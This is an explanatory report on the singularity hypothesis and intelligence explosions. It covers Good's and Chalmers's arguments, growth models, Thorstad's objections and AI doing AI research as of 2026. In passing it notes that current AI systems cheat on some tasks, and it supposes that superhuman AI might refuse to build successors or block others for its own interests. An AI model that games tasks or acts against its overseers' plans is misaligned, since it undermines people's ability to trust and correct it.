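# Whether a technological singularity will occur, and whether philosophers should ask

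## What is meant by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines that improve machines quickly raise intelligence far beyond the human level. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the 1950s, often under the name "intelligence explosion". Computers have helped people build better computers for decades, but it is still unknown whether each improvement could speed up the next enough for machines to surpass human ability within years or months.

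### Good's argument

The classic argument is that of the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The rest is short:

1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
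3. Some of these would be better than the machine that designed them.
4. Each new machine could do the same in turn, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some later quotations leave out this condition.

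Good did not spell out why the machine could improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) did so in *The Singularity*. Suppose humans design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design something more intelligent than the most intelligent machine humans can design. Since humans designed this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and if every machine does what it is capable of, the machines keep getting more intelligent.

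A series of machines, each better than the last, might still improve only a little overall, though. If each gain were half the previous one, the gains would continue forever but never total more than twice the first. The argument also leaves open how long each round of design would take. Good's premises don't support his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good 1962), gives a better idea of what he meant. Good imagined engineers first building a machine with no more mental potential than a small lizard. A far more expensive machine would have the potential of a human baby, and one costing slightly more would have that of a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" development he meant progress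 "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", with no mention of infinity. He considered whether machine intelligence has a ceiling and thought it probably does not. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, but by 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. Both dates have passed, which counts against Good's forecasting but not against his argument, which doesn't include a date.

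### The word "singularity"

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend and colleague, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. It is unclear from the sentence which of them chose the word. In mathematics, a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, near an essential singularity, so the term suits a future that nobody can extrapolate. Ulam's account does not mention intelligent machines.

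Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. A year later, in the magazine *Omni*, he compared the change he expected to the centre of a black hole, which no observer can see into.

Vinge (1993) gave the fuller statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. For Vinge, the singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which might arise in a computer, a large network, people closely joined to machines, or people whose brains biologists have improved. He expected progress to speed up sharply afterwards, and he based his argument on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tries out changes on living animals,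 while humans can try them out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could do this much faster than humans would open a comparable gap between themselves and people. For humans, this would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge thought von Neumann had meant only that ordinary technical progress would become very fast. Vinge wrote that without superhuman minds, the result would be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb. He added that he would be surprised if such minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

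By 2010 the word had drifted, and Chalmers separated three senses of it:

- The loose sense covers any period of ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The conversation Ulam reported fits here, and so does much of the popular writing that followed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts.
- The moderate sense, which Chalmers considers the core one, is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite.
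- The strict sense is a point at which speed and intelligence both go to infinity.

From here on, "technological singularity" has the moderate sense. "Mathematical singularity" means a point in time when a quantity in a model becomes infinite.

People still use the term in the loose sense. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two examples from 2025. Elon Musk declared that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed that "we are past the event horizon". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. The metaphor implies that there is no way back, but it does not specify a rate of progress or a level of ability, so it is hard to see what evidence could count against either claim.

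The strict sense usually also relies on the idea of a speed explosion, a runaway rise in computing speed. The standard version is Ray Solomonoff's 1985 doubling argument, in which fast computers design faster ones. Greater speed does not necessarily bring greater intelligence. Vinge asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Chalmers likewise treats the speed and intelligence explosions as logically independent, though he thinks they would work well together.

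### Three definitions of an intelligence explosion

Settling on "intelligence explosion" does not end the confusion, because writers define that differently too.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses "intelligence explosion" for intelligence that increases rapidly to far beyond the human level, and "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mean a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, so policymakers will probably meet this sense most often. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion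 as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case, in which AI is enough to keep its own progress accelerating without more human researchers or computing power.

Hutter's definition thus concerns how high intelligence gets, that of Chan and colleagues how much the pace picks up, and that of Cunningham and colleagues the mathematical form of the growth. A little arithmetic shows how far apart these are. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use for growth that feeds on itself:

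dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a constant. The exponent p sets how strongly current capability affects the speed of growth. If p = 0, it has no effect, and growth is linear, meaning A rises by the same amount every year. If p = 1, doubling A doubles the speed of growth, and growth is exponential, meaning A rises by the same percentage every year. If p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed of growth, and growth is hyperbolic, meaning the yearly percentage keeps rising.

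The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 and all grow at first by 0.1 a year (k = 0.1).

| Year | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

The exponential quantity doubles about every seven years, forever. The hyperbolic one takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, which produces the mathematical singularity. The three columns differ little for the first five years, so with noisy data it would be hard to tell early on which kind of growth was under way.

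Growth that eventually overtakes every exponential is called super-exponential. Hyperbolic growth is one form of it, but other forms never reach infinity at any finite date. Ord's example is the equation dA/dt = A log A. A quantity that obeys it and starts at 2 reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

A forecaster can predict an intelligence explosion under one definition but not under another. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to take over AI research in 2028, make five years of progress in six months, and then run out of good ideas slightly above the level of the best human researchers. This forecaster predicts an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, but not as Hutter does. A second forecaster expects twenty years of exponential progress at a constant rate, ending with machines far beyond any human. This forecast doesn't meet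 the definition of Chan and colleagues, because a year of progress never takes only months, but it arguably meets Hutter's, depending on whether twenty years counts as rapid.

Both forecasters can reject infinite capabilities, as nearly everyone does. Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, and Chalmers agrees. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will reach infinity. People who use hyperbolic models typically expect reality to depart from the curve before the critical date, but they claim the curve could fit well for a while. That would matter because, as the table shows, a process that followed the hyperbolic column until year 9.9 and then stopped growing would still have grown a hundredfold. An economist who denies an "intelligence explosion" in the sense of Cunningham and colleagues may therefore agree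 with nearly everything that a worried computer scientist means by the phrase.

### What would do the improving

In arguments about present-day AI, *compute* means the computing power available for training AI systems, running them or experimenting with them. Increasing it usually requires more chips and more data centres, which take years to build.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. That amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly two and a half each year. Better algorithms are software, and Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately. Much of the recent debate is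 therefore about an explosion through software alone, on existing chips.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the least precise of these terms. In its broadest sense, it means that a technology contributes to its own improvement, and Cunningham and colleagues observe that this could describe almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and Anthropic says "we are not there yet". Ord applies the term even where humans still do almost all of the work or the gains soon fade. This report uses it in a sense close to Ord's, to mean that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build still better ones.

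The term does not require a single program that rewrites its own code, an image familiar from science fiction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop in Good's argument can run through a whole research organisation, with its AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres. Good himself distinguished building a successor from improving oneself. He wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

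A model's improvements help it produce further improvements only if they make it better at AI research, not just at a task like translating poetry. Even then, progress may not speed up, since each generation could improve by less than the one before. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, treats whether such gains can compound as an open question.

As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and the best ones complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The systems still cheat on some tasks and fail at others, and people are still better at choosing which problems to work on.

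## Chalmers's argument that machines will surpass human intelligence in steps

Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses every human, so it does not explain how anyone would come to build one. Chalmers added the earlier steps in 2010. He also set the whole argument out as premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He uses three labels. AI is machine intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In outline:

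1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is roughly the sum of the three periods. Chalmers chose these limits to be cautious. In 2010 he guessed that human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

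The deadlines matter to the argument. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting because human intelligence is already rising, with average IQ scores going up by about three points a decade. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers pointed out that three centuries at that rate would add 90 points, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

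A *defeater* is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban, and a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. He admits that the boundary is still blurry, since a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the systems never had the capacity. If a lack of chips counts as a defeater, his conclusion could be true even if an intelligence explosion never happens.

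### Premise 1: human-level AI

Chalmers's main argument for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be AI. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its general patterns of behaviour.

Roger Penrose argued that no computer program can reproduce human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that no program can compute. Chalmers replies that the AI in his argument needn't be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses such processes, engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too. John Searle argued that a brain emulation might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. That seems fair here, since a machine that outperformed every scientist would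 change the world whether or not it understood anything. He concedes that the premise could fail if something non-physical directs the brain and nobody can reproduce it, but he sees little evidence for that.

Other critics doubted that emulation was practical. According to Awret (2012), whose *Introduction* opens the symposium on Chalmers's paper, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied both that the brain is a machine in the relevant sense and that people will be able to emulate it. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky thought the brain might be too complex to emulate. Chalmers answered with what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates": a century to simulate cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

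Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live somewhere it did evolve, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. Human existence is therefore weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. They thought the argument could survive this objection, partly because some intelligent abilities evolved separately in several lineages on Earth, including octopuses. Chalmers agreed that the evolutionary argument was worth taking seriously, but in 2012 he treated it as secondary to the argument from emulation.

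### Premise 2: from human level to above it

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing does not give people more intelligent children. Machine learning is probably extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

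Brain emulation, Chalmers's main support for premise 1, poses a problem for premise 2, because a more accurate emulation of an average brain still has only average intelligence. He answers that emulated brains, running fast or in large numbers, would help researchers find an extendible method. This is plausible, though it makes premise 2 depend on a further discovery.

An opponent could also claim that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that human-level machines are the best that humans can build. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the upper limit of intelligence. The premise also requires only one modest improvement on the best human.

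### Premise 3: from above human level to far above it

The third premise draws on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. AI₁ is the first AI+ system, AI₀ is its creator, and δ (delta) is the difference in intelligence between them. If every system from AI₁ onward can create a successor that exceeds its own intelligence by at least δ, and does, the series eventually reaches AI++.

To show that each system can do so, Chalmers relies on the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the *proportionality thesis*. If it is true, a system 10% more intelligent than its creator could design something 10% more intelligent than anything its creator could design.

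Suppose AI++ requires 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example. The table compares a series in which each generation is 10% more capable than the last with one in which the percentage gain halves every time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Both start at a human level of 1.

| Generation | 10% gain each time | Gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
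| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

The first series passes 100 at the 49th generation. The second never exceeds about 1.214, only about a fifth better than a human.

Even if intelligence could grow without limit, it might grow too slowly to matter. If successive generations improved by 10%, then a half of 10%, a third of 10%, a quarter of 10% and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any level, but it would take about 60 billion billion generations to reach 100 times its starting level.

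The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that Chalmers's argument is unsound because a series of shrinking gains can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had ruled this out by definition, since each system in his series exceeds the last by at least δ. The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because McDermott can accept the definition and still doubt that such a series will ever exist. Chalmers agrees that the real question is whether one will.

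Chalmers gives little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He suggests that a 10% gain in relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. He also compares Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in ability led Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. But Turing built on other people's mathematics and engineering, and the comparison is about how useful a design is, not how intelligent the designed system is. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the growth assumptions behind such arguments lack adequate support.

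The thesis could also fail because greater intelligence may not bring greater ability to design intelligent machines. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh's complaint that singularity arguments confuse intelligence at a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences made a similar point with a parody. If people taught someone to surpass all existing teachers, this "superteacher" could produce even better teachers, since teaching teachers is part of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, even though the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Chalmers's diagnosis is that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that human brains limit what any pupil can become. Machines that design other machines might avoid the second problem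 by building larger ones, but whether they would avoid the first is an empirical question.

In the example, Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only 49 generations, not forever. But "soon after" also requires those generations to be short. If each took two years, the series would last 98 years. For the series to finish in 30 years, each could take only about seven months. Chalmers supports the time limit by assuming that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. That would speed up their thinking, but it wouldn't necessarily let them build chips or run experiments faster.

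### Doing without a definition of intelligence

The argument so far assumes that intelligence is a single thing that people could measure in any system. Many researchers deny this. Hutter responds by trying to define intelligence more carefully, while Chalmers tries to do without the concept.

He replaces it with two capacities. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. H is something people care about, such as the ability to solve scientific problems. For any system x, let G(x) be its level of G, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x can create. The argument then has two premises:

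- Humans can create systems with more G than they have themselves, and from then on G′ rises at least in proportion to G.
- A high enough level of G brings any desired level of H.

The argument does not use the word "intelligence". Suppose human G is 1 and people can create a system with a G of 1.1. This system has 1.1 times as much G as its creators, so by the first premise its G′ is at least 1.1 times theirs, or 1.21. It can therefore create a system with a G of 1.21, which can create one with a G of at least 1.331, and so on.

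H can grow much more slowly than G. If a hundredfold rise in H required a thousandfold rise in G, the series would need 73 generations of 10% gains instead of 49. Even a trait that does not come with design ability could increase, provided that good designers can create systems that have it. Chalmers's example is happiness, since a brilliant programmer need not be happy but might be able to build happy machines.

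Defining G as programming ability improves on the original argument, because programming ability is much easier to test than intelligence. But an explosion in G might then produce superb programmers and little else, so the link between G and H needs separate evidence.

### What could prevent it

Chalmers sorts the ways a singularity might fail to happen into three groups.

*Structural obstacles* would mean that no important capacity amplifies itself. There might be an upper limit close to the human level, humans might be unable to start the process, or returns might diminish, which Chalmers considers the most serious obstacle of the three. He also considers the worry that small improvements could lead to a dead end, like a climber who always walks uphill and gets stuck on a minor peak. He answers that designers can see a promising region from a distance and jump to it. Even if intelligence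 soon levelled off, speed could make up for some of the loss. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years.

If there are *correlation obstacles*, a capacity such as programming would grow explosively without improving many others. Chalmers treats the strength of the links between capacities as an open question, but suspects that enough of them will hold to make an explosion interesting.

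*Manifestation obstacles* are the defeaters. Some come from circumstances, such as a catastrophe or a shortage of energy. Others come from motivation, either because those who could take the next step do not want to or because someone stops them.

Chalmers thinks unwillingness is the most likely defeater. He gives no probabilities, and he seems to reach this view partly by elimination. He finds the structural and correlation obstacles serious but not strong enough to overturn the case for an explosion, and he expects energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. Unwillingness could interrupt the process at any step. People might decide not to build AI or AI+, or governments might block it with laws, money or armed force. AI+ systems might not want successors either, because people designed them that way or because they realised that a successor would not serve their interests. They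 might also be able to stop others from building one.

Chalmers saw reasons for doubt here too. Cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, with whom he discussed the subject, agreed that the United States would probably not prevent such research, for fear that a foreign power would succeed first. A single AI+ that strongly valued creating successors might also be enough to set off an intelligence explosion, at least if it was the first AI+, since other AI+ systems might be able to control a later one.

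### Can a machine create a more powerful kind of machine?

The philosophers Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu raise a mathematical objection to Chalmers's argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Artificial Intelligence*. They complain that neither he nor Good explains rigorously how one class of machine creates a more powerful one, and add that a computing machine at one level "cannot possibly create another machine at a higher level". For example, they say that a linear-bounded automaton can't create a Turing machine. Both are idealised computers, but the automaton's working memory can grow only in proportion to the length of its input, while a Turing machine has unlimited memory and can solve problems that the automaton can't.

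The claim is wrong in the ordinary sense of "create". A linear-bounded automaton can print the full design of a Turing machine, which is a finite table of instructions, but it can't in general run that design in its own memory. Chalmers makes the related point in his reply that the mathematics only rules out creation that uses just the machine's internal resources and its digital inputs and outputs. A machine that can also act on the physical world could direct the assembly of something more powerful.

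*Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* argues that the construction of machines deserves a field of its own, separate from computing, and traces the field to von Neumann. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes his view that automata below some critical size can only make simpler automata, while above it the process "can become explosive", with each automaton making more complex ones. He never clearly defined the critical size, so this is a conjecture and not a proof that an explosion is possible.

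Even if the principle were true, it would hardly affect Chalmers's argument, because AI, AI+ and AI++ could all belong to the same computational class. A program that plays chess at random and one that beats the world champion are both ordinary programs. If human minds are no more powerful than Turing machines, then mice, apes and Einstein are all in that class too, and the theory of computation doesn't imply that Einstein is near the top of it.

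In his symposium version of the objection, Bringsjord adds that human minds are more powerful than any Turing machine, so ordinary AI could never reach even the human level. This would threaten premise 1. Chalmers sees little reason to believe that minds have this extra power. If they did, he adds, some natural process in the brain would have to be responsible, and engineers might be able to use that process too. Bringsjord still called the singularity a mathematical impossibility in 2022, in Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord*.

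Samuel Alexander gives a stricter result in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019). He measures an idealised machine's intelligence by the largest ordinals it can name. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity, with ω coming after all the finite numbers, then ω + 1, and so on. Suppose machine X creates machine Y, knows Y's code, and knows that everything Y believes is true. X can then write a program that lists every ordinal Y would name. Because X knows Y makes no mistakes, X can also name an ordinal larger than all of them, so Y is less intelligent than X by this measure.

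Unlike the automata objection, this theorem applies to machines of the same class, but its assumptions are weak. A company that trains a language model has the model's code but does not know that all the model's beliefs are true. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) also describes a loophole in which two machines could each write part of a third and keep their part secret, so that neither knew all of its code. And Y could still be much faster than X and better at solving practical problems, which is most of what people worry about. Alexander's measure captures one kind of mathematical knowledge, and a machine could score lower than its creator on it while being better at designing machines.

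### The premises and the AI of 2026

Recent progress supports premise 1 more than the other premises. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. A year later Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, took a sharp toddler's ability to easily outdo any computer in conversation as evidence against a singularity, but toddlers can no longer do this. The best systems of 2026 are far better than the average person at programming and mathematics, though they still fail at some things most people find easy. Whether AI in Chalmers's sense has already arrived therefore depends on how one weighs different abilities, which is the problem he introduced G and H to avoid.

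Premise 2 has also become stronger. Companies reached this level through machine learning, not by copying a brain, and they have extended the method many times. It now seems unlikely that the first AI will come from a method nobody can improve.

Premise 3 is the hardest to judge. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and Ord mentions that AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices. Chalmers noted that the process need not start at the human level, so a system with uneven abilities could take part in it. But all of this is also compatible with the right-hand column of the table. To decide between the two columns, one would have to measure how much each improvement in AI's research ability adds to the next.

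## The objection that self-improvement would meet diminishing returns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a formula for how fast a self-improving system would advance:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort that goes into improving an AI system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. As the system takes over its own design, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays low for long enough, an intelligence explosion follows. The usual objection is that recalcitrance would rise, because designers find the easy improvements first.

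### Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance

Bostrom gave five reasons, which Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, examines in his paper against the singularity hypothesis:

- If the first human-level AI is an emulated brain, programmers could soon simplify it to run faster, or emulate other people's brains as well.
- A system that has learned from a small collection of texts could learn from a much larger one, such as the whole Library of Congress.
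- Engineers could run the system on faster chips, or on more of them.
- A single software insight might be all that is missing.
- A system might improve slowly until its general reasoning is good enough to work on its own design, and quickly after that.

Thorstad accepts that the first three could happen but sees no reason to think the gains would last. Bostrom conceded that improvements to emulations might soon run into diminishing returns. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, and the progress people have made with it has been limited. Thorstad thinks the last two reasons just restate the hope for an explosion without evidence.

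Bostrom's second and third reasons have held up fairly well since 2014. The language models of 2026 came in large part from using far more text and hardware. But companies needed years and fast-growing budgets to build them, so this is weak evidence for low recalcitrance.

Bostrom also gave an example in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold shortly before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. Two assumptions reproduce these figures. First, people outside the system contribute a constant effort, while the system starts by contributing the same amount and contributes more as its intelligence grows. Second, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by one more unit. The table keeps the first assumption and varies the second. Intelligence starts at 1 in every column.

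| Time | Recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises | Recalcitrance stays constant | Recalcitrance rises with intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 months | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 17 months | 25 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 18 months | infinite | 3 | 2.1 |
| 3 years | – | 7 | 3.1 |
| 10 years | – | 202 | 7 |

Only falling recalcitrance produces a mathematical singularity. But constant recalcitrance still allows a hundredfold increase in intelligence, Chalmers's example of what AI++ might require, in about eight and a half years. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system is only seven times as intelligent after a decade, even though by then it does most of its own design work.

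### Unproven or unlikely?

Thorstad takes his definition of the singularity hypothesis from a 2012 anthology edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues. Such a hypothesis holds that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this will cause a break in human history. In the version he attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems, which grows until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the claim about growth.

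Thorstad calculates that with exponential growth of 2% a year, a thousandfold rise in intelligence would take almost 350 years. Even doubling every two years would take twenty years, so most defenders of the hypothesis assume hyperbolic growth. That growth would also have to last, and in human population it did not. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but in December 2026 it is a little over 8 billion.

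Commenting on Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper, a reader asked why an explosion would need to last more than a few days. Thorstad answered that a short burst of acceleration would end like the population boom, which had an impressive result but did not break with history. The reader replied that the break comes when humans stop being the most intelligent agents, however long growth continues. That seems right if machines start near the human level. Thorstad's definition of the hypothesis may include a thousandfold rise, but people could lose their lead much sooner.

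Refuting the arguments for an explosion shows that it is unproven. To show that it is unlikely, a critic also needs evidence against it or a reason to consider it improbable from the start. Thorstad's wording shifts between these two claims. In the abstract of the 2022 working paper he called the growth assumptions "implausible", and in the published abstract he calls them "undersupported". Yet he also writes in the published paper that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". Part of his caution may be professional habit. In a forum comment about a different hypothesis, he explained that he calls arguments inconclusive in his papers to let readers choose their own probabilities, and that referees would reject numbers he hadn't adequately supported.

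The first of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt is meant to show that sustained hyperbolic growth in intelligence is unlikely, not just unproven. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence. Since such growth would be extraordinary, he concludes that people should give it little credence until somebody produces a strong argument for it.

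How low the starting probability should be depends on what one compares the claim with. Most technologies never grow hyperbolically for long. But another reader of Kruus's *Summary* pointed to estimates that the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically over the very long run, and thought it hardly extraordinary to expect such growth to continue. This reader admitted that an economic singularity would not strictly imply one in intelligence. Thorstad rejects this reading of economic history. So his first reason will persuade people who already find explosive growth bizarre, but do little to persuade others.

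### Harder problems, better researchers

His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. He also cites a study by Bloom and colleagues that found an eighteen-fold drop in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014.

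Replacing human researchers with AI systems wouldn't restore the supply of easy discoveries, since the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Even a small decline in research productivity would compound over many rounds of self-improvement. If each generation of AI made research 5% less productive, the same effort would achieve about 8% as much after the 49 generations in the earlier example.

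But by then the researchers would be much better too. In a blog post, Thorstad wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace of doubling must steadily slow, even if AI does all the research. The reader who raised the history of the economy called this a mistake, and added that the published paper avoids it. Progress can accelerate while each doubling gets harder, if research output grows faster than the difficulty.

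Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes a year, and research output doubles whenever ability does. If each later doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes just under seven, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows down only in the second.

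Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI made a similar point in the discussion under Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024). He wrote that standard economic models include strongly diminishing returns to research, yet predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most of the work in the economy and the proceeds can buy more AI. Thorstad replied that his paper never treated diminishing returns as "a decisive obstacle", because anyone can overcome them in theory by assuming faster growth elsewhere. He listed them as one reason for doubt, and was still waiting for a strong argument on the other side. He added that his subject was a technological singularity, which economic models did not address.

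His first answer is fair, but it concedes a good deal. Falling research productivity in medicine and farming shows only that progress takes increasing effort. It doesn't show whether AI would supply effort faster than the requirement grows, because better crops don't produce better crop researchers, as better AI might produce better AI researchers. On its own, this second reason leaves an explosion unproven. To show that one is unlikely, Thorstad would have to show that the effort required would grow faster than the effort AI supplies.

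### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's third reason, which he takes from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, is that a step that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole process. If a computation spends nine-tenths of its time on steps that engineers can speed up and one-tenth on a step they can't, it can never run more than ten times faster. AI research has many steps that could be the slow one, such as mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity, and nobody expects all of them to suddenly become thousands of times faster.

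A reader of Harris's summary objected that the inputs to AI progress can partly replace one another. Researchers who run short of data can look for methods that need less, or use computing power to generate more. Another reader asked why bottlenecks had not prevented superhuman play at chess and Go. Both replies suggest that a shortage of one input is less likely to stop progress altogether. But some step will always be the slowest, and it will still limit the overall speed of progress.

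A tenfold limit on acceleration rules out a thousandfold speedup, but it would still allow five years of progress in six months, which meets Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion. Bottlenecks are good evidence against Bostrom's "fast" takeoff, which would last minutes, hours or days, at least if it needs new hardware. They are much weaker evidence against a takeoff that lasts a few years or relies on better software.

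Thorstad's fourth reason is that rapid growth runs into resource limits and the laws of physics. The best transistors are only about ten atoms across, new chip plants cost billions of dollars, and engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats. They may find ways around some of these limits, but he expects growth to slow while they look.

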